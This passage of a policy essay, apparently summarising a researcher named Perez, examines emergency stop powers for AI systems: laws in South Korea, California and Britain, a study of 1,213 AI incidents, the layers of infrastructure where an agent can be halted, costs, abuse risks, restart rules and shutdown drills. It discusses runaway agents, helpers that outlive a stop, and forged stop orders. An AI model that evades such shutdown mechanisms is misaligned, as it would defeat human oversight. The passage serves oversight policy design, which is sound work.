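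South Korea's power comes closest to an emergency brake. A company must comply with a request unless it has good cause not to. But the law lets dozens of officials make the request and doesn't name one to lead, so in an emergency each agency might wait for another to act.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents, but it gives the agency that receives the reports no power to stop anything. The state's nearest equivalent to a stop order is a rule on labeling AI output. If a business customer alters a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-made, the provider must revoke the license within 96 hours of finding out. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every copy under their control, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt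 critical infrastructure.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers create powers to shut down data centers, or the AI systems in them, in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. ControlAI, a campaign group that helped with the proposal, says more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. The government did not accept the amendment. Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

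The British proposal would cover data centers as well as the company that made the model. None of the seven binding laws does this. It could help if a developer was unable or unwilling to act. But one data center may serve thousands of unrelated businesses, so ministers would need to use the narrower option of shutting down a particular AI system whenever the operator could identify it.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

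Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each independently classified 1,400 incidents, recording whether anything had stopped the system, what had stopped it, and what could have. Perez fixed the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole collection, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

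In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. The other 241 stops came from several sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

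The 80 percent figure shows that reported harms usually ran their course, but it does not measure how often a well-designed stop would fail. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, so a fatal car crash counts as unstopped even if nobody had time to intervene. Successful stops are also less likely to make the news and enter the database.

Among the 972 unstopped cases, Perez counted 340 in which someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had set one up. Perez classified 126 of these gaps as technical and 506 as legal, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use.

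The legal share depends heavily on one rule. Perez told both models to classify deepfakes and similar AI-made content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps would cut the legal share from 80 percent to 41 percent. Either classification is reasonable, because platforms can delete a fake video once they find it, but reliable screening before publication is not technically feasible.

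Only 20 percent of the gaps for physical harms were legal, as were 14 percent (5 of 35) of those for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. A law giving officials more authority would not have helped in most of those cases, because there was no working stop to order.

The 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involved 15 vehicles and 8 robots but only 6 software agents, so they are weak evidence about the agents that companies now deploy. Perez's counts also imply that in 47 other incidents with agentic systems, a stop was available and nobody used it. Unused stops were therefore more common than missing technology, which is a reason to assign someone the duty to stop a system as well as to build the means to do it.

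The classifications are uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but because most incidents had no stop, they would have agreed about 63 percent of the time by chance. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent of incidents. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of 5. The broad finding that most incidents had no stop still holds, because 83 percent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout had none. The autonomy findings are weaker, because the models were least consistent about how autonomous a system was.

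### Who controls the parts

An official with clear authority to order a stop still has to know whom to call. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. A different company may control each one. If a developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may keep running and carry out instructions it has already received. If the agent's owner shuts down the program instead, the model is still available to start another.

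Perez found no law in force that covers the last three places, and none that requires a halt at several places together. The EU's rules mostly specify who must inform whom, and they don't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. The group could not compel any member to act, so it depended on goodwill. That approach might work again when every company wants the same outcome, but it is a poor plan if one of them would lose a major customer by cooperating.

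Perez proposes that every company in control of one of these places keep a working means of stopping agents and agree on a shared plan in advance. A regulator could then send one order identifying the activity to stop, and each company would know its part. Companies must be able to verify the sender's identity and authority, because otherwise an attacker could shut down a system with a convincing message. The agent should have no part in deciding whether the order is valid.

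### What a stop costs other people

A regulator that orders a stop also takes a service away from people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew in June. Its other models stayed online, so most customers could presumably switch to a weaker one. The loss was probably greater for security teams that needed the strongest model. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s team met Trump officials to unwind the Fable export ban* reports that nearly 80 technical experts and chief executives signed a letter saying the order had taken strong models away from defenders.

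Whether a stop is worth its cost depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose a runaway agent would do $2 billion of damage a day if the danger is real.

| Type of stop | Cost per day | Worth ordering if the chance of real danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one pattern of use | $1 million | 0.05% |
| Withdraw the model, with a backup available | $20 million | 1% |
| Withdraw the model, with no backup | $200 million | 10% |

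The calculation assumes that each stop would prevent all the damage, which is most doubtful for the narrowest stop. But it shows why regulators should want companies to have backups, which let an official act on much weaker evidence.

A stop can also do damage that outlasts it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government issued a second, similar order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company's customers might likewise switch to a foreign supplier during a long shutdown and never return.

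Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI. This could fall short of normal service, as long as a hospital could still decide which patients to treat first and a bank could still authorize payments. Maintaining this backup would cost money every year even if no emergency came, so it makes most sense for services people cannot do without for a day. It would also protect those services against ordinary breakdowns.

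### The risk of abuse

The June order also shows that personal relations can influence a stop. Sources told Axios that poor relations between Anthropic and the administration contributed to it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity, although that order was voluntary. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, though an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

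The officials may have acted in good faith, since they had received warnings from several companies and lifted the controls within three weeks. But outsiders cannot tell a cautious order from a vindictive one if the government publishes neither its evidence nor its standard. The effect spread beyond Anthropic. That month, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were voluntary.

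Perez recommends that every emergency order state its reasons, expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and be open to prompt review. Expiry may be the most valuable of these protections, because the government must act to keep an order in force. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that wants an order ended must challenge it, and the order continues if the Secretary does nothing. With a seven-day limit, the order would lapse unless the Secretary showed again that it was necessary.

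### Who decides when a system may restart

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor any law in Perez's survey specifies who may return an AI system to service or on what evidence. This encourages long shutdowns, because an official who restores a system too early will take the blame for any accident, while the harm from waiting falls on other people.

Aviation already has such rules, as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX showed. In 2013 the US regulator had also grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly each aircraft again once they had modified its battery system by an approved method, without waiting for investigators to finish explaining the cause. This is a useful precedent for AI because investigators may never fully explain why a model behaved as it did. A regulator could still require a barrier that blocks the behavior and have independent testers try to get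 past it.

A stop order could state from the start what the company must fix, who will test the repair and how quickly the testers must report their results. The company should preserve the weights and logs before changing anything, or the testers won't be able to reproduce the problem.

The operator can then restore access gradually. If a fault used to appear once in 100,000 sessions, about 300,000 sessions without a recurrence would give reasonable confidence that it is now rarer. A service with 10 million sessions a day could collect this evidence in one day by readmitting 3 percent of its users. The method suits accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker who knows of a remaining weakness can wait until everyone has access again.

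### A drill for the whole chain

The AI Kill Switch Act requires officials to verify a stop only after a real order. A drill beforehand could test every step, from signing the order to stopping the last server.

A regulator could place 200 harmless, marked agent tasks with several cloud providers and customers, and some of the agents would start helpers. The regulator would then order the companies, on an unannounced day, to suspend that pattern of use. Auditors would record when each company verified the order, when the last marked agent and helper stopped, and whether any instructions already sent still took effect. They would also count the ordinary customers who lost service.

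If all 200 agents stopped, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent. Among a million real agents, that would leave 15,000 running, so the regulator would need to repeat the drill with more agents and different companies.

The regulator should also send a forged order, which every company ought to refuse, and a valid one late at night, when the usual staff are away. In a separate exercise, a hospital could work for a day without its AI systems, with staff ready to switch them back on if patients were at risk. Finally, the companies would have to restart the marked agents under the published conditions, and the auditors would check that no task had run twice and no record was missing.
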